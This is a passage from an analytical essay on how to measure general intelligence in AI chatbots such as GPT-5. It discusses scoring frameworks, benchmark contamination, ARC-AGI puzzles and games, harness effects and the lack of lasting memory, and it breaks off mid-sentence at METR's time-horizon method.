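He also applies stricter averages within each area, with odd results. GPT-5 received full marks for turning speech into text and two thirds of the marks for the quality of its voice, but none for rhythm, judging music or telling apart the sounds that make up words. A weighted geometric mean lowers its hearing score from 60% to about 1%. A person with no sense of rhythm would see a similar drop in their score but would be no less able to follow a conversation. A severe penalty for a missing ability is reasonable only if other abilities depend on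 it.

Averages of any kind also can't penalise a gap that nobody tested. Fourati applied his measure to 17 tests that Google had reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model, covering subjects such as science, programming and reading charts. The model scored 67%, but none of the tests measured whether it could remember something a week later. Fourati acknowledges that such a score applies only to the abilities tested.

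### Abilities that sustain each other

A list of scores also leaves out how the abilities are connected. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, borrows an idea from the philosophy of biology, the homeostatic property cluster. Members of a species share many features, though no single feature is required of every member, and causes such as common ancestry and interbreeding keep the features together. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is similarly a set of abilities together with whatever keeps them working when conditions change. If a tired person's working memory fails, for example, she can take notes, slow down, or use a method she learned long ago.

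On this account, some abilities matter more than others because more depends on them. Reynolds argues, for example, that a slow system can still learn and reason given time, while a fast one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He therefore objects to giving memory storage and speed the same weight.

Reynolds's own illustrative weights don't solve the problem, though. He gives reasoning 14% of the total and cuts memory storage from 10% to 7%, which would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. This happens because he bases the weights mainly on how closely each ability correlates with *g*, a poor guide to the importance of abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering last week. He presents the weights as a starting point, to be revised once experimenters can weaken one ability in an AI and measure the damage to the rest.

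Reynolds's proposed tests of stability are more useful. In one, testers teach a system something new, check that it has learned it, and ask again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without notes or tools. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly after the lesson, then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has kept three quarters, half and a quarter of what it learned, so its average retention is 50%. In another, the system gets five attempts at a hard problem, with a little feedback after each, and testers measure whether its errors shrink. The third checks whether the profile of strengths and weaknesses keeps its shape when testers rephrase the questions or take tools away. Reynolds combines the three results with a geometric mean, so a system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55 instead of the 0.67 that an ordinary average would give.

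Fourati and Reynolds both start from people, in whom reasoning needs working memory and knowledge needs lasting memory. GPT-5's scores show that this needn't be true of a machine at a given moment. It had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. A person who had never been able to store memories could not have learned the mathematics, but GPT-5 had acquired it in training and could use it without learning anything further. It would still need to store memories when the work required something that wasn't in its training, such as the habits of a particular workshop. Reynolds predicts that systems with poor retention will do much worse than others on new multi-step problems after three days, even if they start out equally good at reasoning. He reports no experiment that has tested this.

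It may also be unfair to test a system without its tools. Reynolds accepts that notebooks and calculators make people more capable, and wants to separate such help from props that hide a missing ability. In his invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 65% when it loses its database, while another's falls from 80% to 20%. The comparison helps show whether an ability lies in the system or in its tools. But what a system can contribute depends more on whether those tools will be available when people need them. Civilisation has depended on writing for thousands of years, and a modern bank would work very badly without its records.

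### Do strong scores on some tests predict the rest?

If all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, high scores in a few areas would be good evidence about the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked whether they do by treating language models like people taking an intelligence test. He collected published results for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his main tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

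He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum accounted for 90% of the variation among the 19 models, compared with typically 40 to 60% in human intelligence tests. A model that did well at programming was very likely to do well at science too.

This is partly because developers improved everything over time, so a model from 2024 beat one from 2023 on nearly every test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still accounted for 77% of the variation. He cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66%. The common factor also seems to have weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the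 fall to laboratories moving from a shared approach of larger models and more data towards different designs and specialities. A later figure of 64% rests on only four models and four tests, and he could not confirm statistically that a second factor had appeared.

When Krakauer removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative. He infers that the models contain specialised abilities that trade off against one another. But the negative correlations are probably in large part a result of the arithmetic. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from his marks, a pupil who is above zero in French has to be below zero in something else. With five tests that contribute about equally to the common factor, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 even if no ability comes at the expense of another, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

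The common factor is real, but its cause is unclear. It might come from a shared ability, similar training text, or the amount of computing power used in training. The factor connects only the abilities that the tests measured, and all five tests consist of written questions that a model can answer in one sitting. If every model scores zero on memory storage, that score can't correlate with anything, so models with no lasting memory could still show a nearly perfect common factor.

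### What the tests leave out

The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues is much broader than those five tests, but it covers the seven abilities behind civilisation very unevenly. Learning through language, reasoning and lasting memory carry substantial weight, while planning is worth 1% of the total. GPT-5 received full marks for planning. The sample problem is to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities with limited flights and an appointment to keep. The trip lasts two weeks, but planning it takes minutes, and nobody carries out the plan or has to revise it when something goes wrong. A farmer's plan for the year is harder because it has to work despite bad weather, changed circumstances and the farmer's own mistakes.

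The scoring barely covers cooperation. The closest item, worth 2%, tests whether a system understands that other people may not know what it knows. In one question, a shopper carries a closed can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system must say whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 received full marks here too. This kind of understanding is useful for cooperation, but it is different from sharing out work, keeping a bargain, or noticing that a partner has stopped keeping their side.

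There is no direct test of the ability to improve inherited knowledge. The closest tasks involve giving several solutions to a practical problem, such as getting a reluctant child to school. These tasks measure how readily a system comes up with ideas. The system doesn't have to try an idea, find that it works badly and make it better, so it could score 100% without having improved anything.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Reynolds also treats physical skills as a separate subject. The argument is sensible up to a point, since a better robot arm wouldn't make GPT-5 better at thinking.

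Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated. The way people learn a craft is a good reason to take her doubt seriously. A beginner at pottery already has working hands, and years of practice mostly train the brain to predict how wet clay will move, feel when a wall is getting too thin, and correct the pressure before the pot collapses. A test that treats physical skill as a matter of equipment leaves out a great deal of learning and prediction.

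The scoring doesn't measure only mental abilities either. Vision and hearing make up a fifth of the total, so a deaf adult could lose up to ten points and still be fully able to run a company or design a bridge. A person who can judge by touch whether a joint will hold gets no credit for it. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and judging which way to pull a zip round a suitcase. This suggests that its difficulty with physical things wasn't only due to having no hands, although a test based on pictures doesn't measure how well it would have learned from handling real objects.

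### One person or a whole community?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. Reynolds makes a related distinction between abilities that go together within a person, because of how the brain develops and works, and abilities that go together across a population, because of schools, tools and shared upbringing. He evaluates single systems and treats the population as background.

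If general intelligence means what made civilisation possible, then accumulated tools and institutions are a large part of it. Krakauer takes this view furthest. He argues that most of what makes humans mentally distinctive, including mathematics, writing and science, came from these tools and institutions after the brain had stopped changing substantially. In his view, testing a modern chatbot without its tools is like judging a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together, and that a pure general factor of intelligence is then no longer well defined.

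This goes too far if it means that the individual no longer matters, since someone still has to learn to use the tools. But he is right that a person doesn't need every ability. Suppose a hunter scores 90 at tracking and 10 at making spears, while a toolmaker scores the reverse. Each has a geometric mean of 30 and would look badly unbalanced on Fourati's measure. If they exchange meat for spears, the pair has 90 at both. Applying such an average to each person would give specialists low scores, even though specialisation is one of the main things that made cities productive.

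But the two can only make this exchange if they understand each other, remember what they agreed, and trust each other enough to hand something over today in return for something next month. Each of them needs some of these abilities. A village can manage with one good smith, because everyone else can use the tools he makes, but not with only one person who understands speech or only one who keeps promises. So communities can divide up physical skill, invention and much technical reasoning among their members, but most members need at least a modest ability to learn from others, remember and cooperate.

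The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that works with people. They can keep its records, remind it of last week's decision and build what it designs, while it supplies mathematics and knowledge that most of them lack. A thousand copies of GPT-5 could not help each other in this way, because every copy has the same strengths and gaps. They could write notes for one another, but the information would then be stored in the notes and managed by separate software. GPT-5's strengths could therefore make up for its missing memory only if something outside the model supplied that memory.

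## Did these chatbots reason about new problems or recall old answers?

Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that GPT-5 relied on a vast number of shallow patterns, much as someone might get around town on memorised routes. Sending that person somewhere new would show whether they could find their way without one. Researchers can test a chatbot similarly by setting a problem that its training text didn't contain, and deciding beforehand which results would point to recall and which to reasoning.

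If a chatbot mostly recalls answers, its success should depend on how closely a problem resembles its training text. It should do well at a hard problem that hundreds of websites explain, and fail at an easy but unfamiliar one. If it mostly reasons, its success should depend on how many steps a problem takes and how they fit together, and much less on whether the setting is familiar.

Reasoning can be hard to tell apart from recall, because people and chatbots can recall methods as well as answers. Hardly anyone has seen 7,391 × 4,826 worked out, but anyone who remembers long multiplication can do it. Civilisation also needed people who could cope when no known method worked.

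### Test problems seen in training

Recall certainly contributed to some good scores. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, consists of 500 real faults in public software. A model has to repair each fault, given a description of it and the program as it stood at the time. But the human programmers' repairs are public too, so they can end up in training text.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem's text. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that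 the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI doesn't estimate how much recall raised scores overall, and it also found errors in the test that lowered them. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, often failed. In 59.4% of them, a faulty check or description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a programmer who had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a replacement test but later estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too.

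### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet proposed a different kind of test in 2019. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after an afternoon. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs his tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn anything that people can learn, just as efficiently. This is close to the civilisation sense because it covers skills that nobody has needed yet, but it doesn't require the system to still have a skill a week after learning it.

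*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle usually gives two to five examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, some coloured rectangles contain different numbers of holes, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle that has as many holes as it does. Nobody could know this rule beforehand, but finding it requires only counting and an understanding of shapes. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores off the internet.

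Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public and found no clear link between people's results and their occupation or their experience of mathematics or programming. The researchers left out puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, so at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set. This is why the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of them. Averaged over the puzzles, 75% of attempts succeeded, and leaving out the other puzzles raised this figure.

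The chatbots of 2025 did far worse. Chollet and colleagues report 3.0% for o3, and regard anything under 5% as noise. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives 9.9% for GPT-5 at a high level of reasoning. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* lists 18% for the stronger version that OpenAI released in October. The models did far better on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which look much the same.

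| Share of puzzles solved | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 (medium reasoning), spring 2025 | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), August 2025 | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most of the older puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning. Simple programs in a 2020 contest, most of which tried enormous numbers of ready-made steps, had between them solved 49% of the secret puzzles. GPT-5's 66% is therefore only moderate evidence of reasoning. Its fall to 10% on the newer puzzles is equally hard to interpret, because they are both less like anything on the internet and more complicated. Several rules may apply at once, or each step may depend on the result of the last. A system that relied on recall would do badly at them, but so would one that could reason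 only for a step or two. Either way, GPT-5 did far worse than ordinary people on these puzzles, which took people less than three minutes on average.

By July 2026 that was no longer true of the best models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for Anthropic's model, and Epoch AI's page lists a best score of 96%. The foundation doubts that better reasoning fully explains these scores. A developer who can't see the secret puzzles can still have a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, a model may not find a secret puzzle very new. The foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that models had seen ARC data. The model described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code.

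The quotation shows that Gemini was familiar with the format, not that it knew any answers. The foundation's 2025 contest provides better evidence of what practice can do. The winning team scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial chatbots, after training it on artificial puzzles and adapting it further during the test. It did better than GPT-5 Pro, although the two scores come from separate sets of secret puzzles. People also improve with practice, which isn't cheating, but Chollet considers a skill that took enormous practice weak evidence of intelligence.

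### Long puzzles and planetary orbits

Two well-known studies from 2025 concluded that AI models had learned something shallower than their results suggested. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took puzzles with simple rules and made them longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

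The team tested reasoning models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, but not GPT-5, which had not yet been released. Longer reasoning helped with puzzles of medium length. Beyond a certain length, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that length, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the correct procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

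Success rates can fall this suddenly without a sudden failure of reasoning. A solver that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will complete 86% of five-disk puzzles without a mistake, 28% of eight-disk ones and under 1% of ten-disk ones. It's also unsurprising that the procedure didn't help, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programmers and the models had probably been trained on its solution already. Many people who understand the puzzle perfectly would make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten disks require. They would do better to write a short program, which ChatGPT could also write and run.

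*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves only about 16 for each move, including all the reasoning. The comment also points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people.

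These objections explain the failures on the longest puzzles but not the earliest ones. The models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, where the limit allowed about 250 tokens a move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31, almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, we would expect a model that relied on recall to fail in this way, and this is better evidence of recall than the collapse itself. But River Crossing also gives a solver more choices at each step and more ways to break the rules.

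In the other study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained their own small network, of the same general type as a language model, to predict where planets would go next in millions of simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. The team then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, to find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

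The network predicted the forces poorly. When the team searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. The same search found Newton's law from the predictions of another model, which received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

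The comparison is a little unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, which makes it very hard to infer from positions. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. A better defence is that Johannes Kepler also described the orbits accurately without finding the law behind them, and nobody concludes that he couldn't reason. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the network's failure to a lack of suitable inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards certain kinds of pattern.

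The experiment shows that this network could make excellent predictions without understanding the causes, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 worked. GPT-5 had learned from physics textbooks as well as from data and could state Newton's law on request. Recalling a law is different from discovering it, but someone who knows it can use it to solve new problems.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games that, unlike puzzles on a page, require the player to find things out by trial. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

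Ten people tried each game, and most attempts lasted a few minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten completed. As with the puzzles, "humans can solve 100%" means that some of the people who tried each game completed it, not that all of them did.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, and the foundation limits the credit for beating it. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In a game of five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the total, so a model could complete the first level of every game as efficiently as a person and score under 7%.

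At release, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, scored 0.20%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5. These scores are so low partly because the scoring formula is severe, but also because the models rarely got far. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Anthropic's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

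Some of the early difficulty may have come from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitates five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, as they do in the originals. Five games are a small sample, and the researchers couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly. But the result suggests that the models had more trouble with the spatial side of these games than with their logic. This is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for visual reasoning in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

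### The model and its harness

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The second uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it grows too long.

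OpenAI had complained about the common harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and, in long games, the record of its oldest moves. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. Chollet replied that a harness built for the test is unacceptable but general settings available to every customer are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

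The distinction is sensible because a harness can contain the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but still scored 0% on another. The harness supplied strategies that people had worked out, and those strategies didn't carry over to the other game. OpenAI's harness, by contrast, supplied only the model's own earlier thoughts.

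So Astra scored 37 points higher because it could use its earlier reasoning, not because anyone told it how to play. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, compared with 62.7% at its highest setting with the common one. A player who forgot every thought after each move could reason well and still play badly. The higher score is a better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, while the lower one better reflects what it can do when it has to decide for itself what will be worth remembering.

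But the harness doesn't account for all of Astra's lead over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, scores from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average person is right, Astra's 62.7% is probably also above what an average person would score, because the games behind it are harder for people than the public ones.

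Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with OpenAI's harness at the highest reasoning setting. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. This is much closer to modelling how a game works than to memorising sequences of moves.

By this measure Astra acquired the skills as efficiently as people did, but the measure counts only actions, not cost or any practice Astra had in training. The secret set has 55 games, so even the cheaper 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life.

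### Was the ability nearly there in 2025?

The rapid gains of 2026 could mean that GPT-5 already had most of the ability it needed, and that longer reasoning and better harnesses soon brought it out. Developers could also have produced the gains by training newer models on a kind of task missing from earlier training.

Sol's improvement without any change to its weights gives the first explanation some support, as does the harness that raised GPT-5's own Olympiad results. But that explanation doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-2 results well. GPT-5 failed about nine in ten of those puzzles, even though each fits easily into its context window and it could reason at length without losing anything. Its successors therefore needed more than better note-keeping to improve on that score.

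If training on similar tasks explained the models' success, they should do well on a familiar kind of test and much worse on the next new one. Claude Opus 5's results roughly fit this pattern. At the same level of reasoning, it scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is imperfect because the ARC-AGI-3 games are scored more strictly and Opus played them with the common harness. By September, the games were also no longer a new kind of test. The foundation deliberately made the secret games unlike the public ones, so narrow practice is less likely to explain Astra's success, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained it on.

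In March, before Astra, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI models could reason only in fields where they had enough knowledge and where training could check their answers, while human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". This overstates the difference. Franklin's men could reason as well as anyone, and they died because they didn't know how to live in the Arctic. People also spend years learning methods that others worked out, and they reason much better in fields they know.

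Both explanations are probably partly right. Training on many kinds of problem may give a model a general ability to reason, just as schooling improves a child's, and Astra's performance on games it had never seen suggests that some general ability had developed by 2026. GPT-5 had a weaker form of it. It could solve most of the simpler secret puzzles and many new mathematical problems, which memorised answers alone can't explain, but it usually failed when several unfamiliar rules had to work together. A person might overcome that weakness with practice, but a copy of GPT-5 from August 2025 is no better at these puzzles today, and OpenAI had to train new models to improve on it.

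## Could they learn from experience and carry through long work?

People usually get much better at a job over six months, but a chatbot of 2025 could do the same job every day for that long without improving, unless its developer replaced the model or somebody improved the software and instructions around it. This affects two of the abilities behind civilisation, lasting memory and long plans. The two are easy to confuse, because a system that fails at a long job may have forgotten something, made a careless mistake, or lacked a suitable tool.

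### Six months in a new job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks memory is the main problem. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to publish and help him write essays. Language models should do well at these tasks, which are short and involve only language, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more troubled that the models never improved, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing for themselves what his audience liked and how they could work better.

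Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

His standard for real learning on the job is a video editor who, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience. In June 2025 he thought there was an even chance that an AI would manage this by 2032. He saw models learn within a session. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good, but by the next session the model had lost what it learned.

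The saxophone is an unusually hard case because playing it depends on breath, fingers and hearing, which written instructions convey badly. Office work is easier to write down. A new bookkeeper can read, for example, that a certain client always pays late in December. But an experienced bookkeeper also knows many things she has never thought to write down, and Patel's editors had gained this kind of knowledge.

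### Where could a chatbot keep what it learned?

GPT-5's weights held an enormous amount of knowledge but no longer changed after training, so anything it learned on the job had to go into the context window. In an interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy calls the knowledge in the weights a hazy recollection of the training documents and compares the context window to working memory. A chatbot can usually say something roughly correct about a well-known book, but it does much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

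Patel compared how much Meta's Llama 3 stores for each token in its training data and for each token in its context. The version with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage in the weights for each token. When the model runs, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. This exaggerates the difference in information, because identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits, and the model could recompute the intermediate results from the text. But storing those results makes details in the context much easier to use.

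The context window is too small to hold a whole job, though. A new employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would reach GPT-5's input limit of roughly 200,000 words in ten working days. Six months of work would come to about twelve times that limit.

Developers try to get round this with notes. Software can condense a long history into a summary, or store documents and add relevant passages to the context when a request seems to need them. The article *Continual Learning* says these workarounds create only an illusion of memory, and gives the example of a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would solve that problem, but notes are less useful for skills and for details whose importance nobody foresaw. Patel found that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won improvement to a program after condensing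 its history, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Losses like this compound. If each round of summarising has a 95% chance of keeping a detail, that detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds and less than a 2% chance of surviving 80.

Developers could instead keep changing the weights, but new learning can damage old learning because the same weights serve many tasks. The simplest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight. If we train it to double numbers, the weight becomes 2. Training it to triple them then changes the weight to 3, and the network can no longer double. A large model has billions of weights and can hold many skills at once, but further training can still spoil some of them, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hundreds of millions of people also share one model, so something it learned from one customer might reach another.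 And if the model kept changing, safety testers could no longer be sure that people were using the version the testers had examined.

Karpathy thinks people learn from experience partly in their sleep, when the brain seems to turn the day's events into lasting changes. Language models had no such stage. He suggests that such a stage might review what happened, generate practice material from it, and train a small set of extra weights for each user.

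OpenAI learned from how people used ChatGPT by collecting conversations, adjusting the router and training new models. But this took months and the results were the same for everyone, so it could improve the average answer without teaching the system what one podcaster likes.

### Learning from few examples

Even if a chatbot could update its weights while it worked, it might learn too slowly for this to help. An editor may change her habits after one remark from her employer, whereas training usually needs many examples.

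Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this the more basic weakness. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he says models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks language models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then on extra problems they generate. This would explain why a model with excellent test results can fix one fault in a program, introduce another, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

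Sutskever's other example is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice. Evolution may explain much of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, although neither existed until recently, and Sutskever infers that humans have a better method of learning. His argument resembles the one from astrophysics and has the same weakness, because people may learn mathematics by reusing older abilities.

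He also suggests that the teenager needs no examiner because she can tell while driving that she is doing badly, and correct herself at once. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form gives a model only a score at the end of each attempt. Karpathy describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematical problem and gets three right. Training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, and when only 3% of attempts succeed it carries about 0.2 bits on average, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. Over enough attempts, training separates the useful steps from the useless ones, but no employee could repeat a task that many times to learn it.

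Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the difference may be only a matter of degree. He guesses that people at work also notice when something went well or badly and adjust, much as in reinforcement learning. He thinks AI is worse at judging its own success and learns less from each attempt, but is improving at both. He also thinks further training with existing methods would probably have solved Patel's problem with podcasts, if a company had offered that training as an easy-to-use product.

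One of Karpathy's experiences shows that a model can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. In 2025 he wrote a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple imitation of ChatGPT. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating several processors with his own, but the coding models he tried kept recommending the standard one. His version was in the code they were given, so better memory would not have helped. They apparently relied more on what they had learned in training than on the evidence in their context.

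### How big is the missing piece?

The most optimistic detailed answer came in October 2025 from Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) divide progress into ordinary engineering, standard breakthroughs such as the first reasoning models, and rare changes that reshape the field. They expect ordinary engineering to deal with GPT-5's weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed and invented facts. They expect lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, to need more than that, but think a standard breakthrough will probably be enough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he says newer models have made him more confident.

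Karpathy also thinks the problems can be solved, but expects it to take about a decade to produce an AI that a firm could use like an employee or an intern. He admits that this is intuition, based on about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, sees an even chance that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expects AI to take over programming first and then speed up the research needed to find the missing method. The two men disagree mostly about whether AI will be doing that research, so both could be right about how hard the problem is.

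In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a conversation with Patel that broad training and long contexts might be enough without learning on the job. If a model already has most of a profession's knowledge, it may need only a few pages about a particular firm. This is plausible for a lawyer's knowledge of the law but less so for the video editor, because earlier training can't include what Patel will find out next spring about his own audience. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that companies were paying heavily to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models could soon teach themselves such skills at work, and that if they can't, AGI is not close.

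In the same essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that some laboratory would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level would take another five to ten years. Others are looking for a new approach. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method they have developed. They aim to build a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but they have yet to show that the method works at anything like this size.

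### Measuring the length of a task

Researchers have measured long work much more thoroughly than lasting memory. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The AI attempts each task about six times, with tools, and software scores most of the results.

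METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It amounts to:

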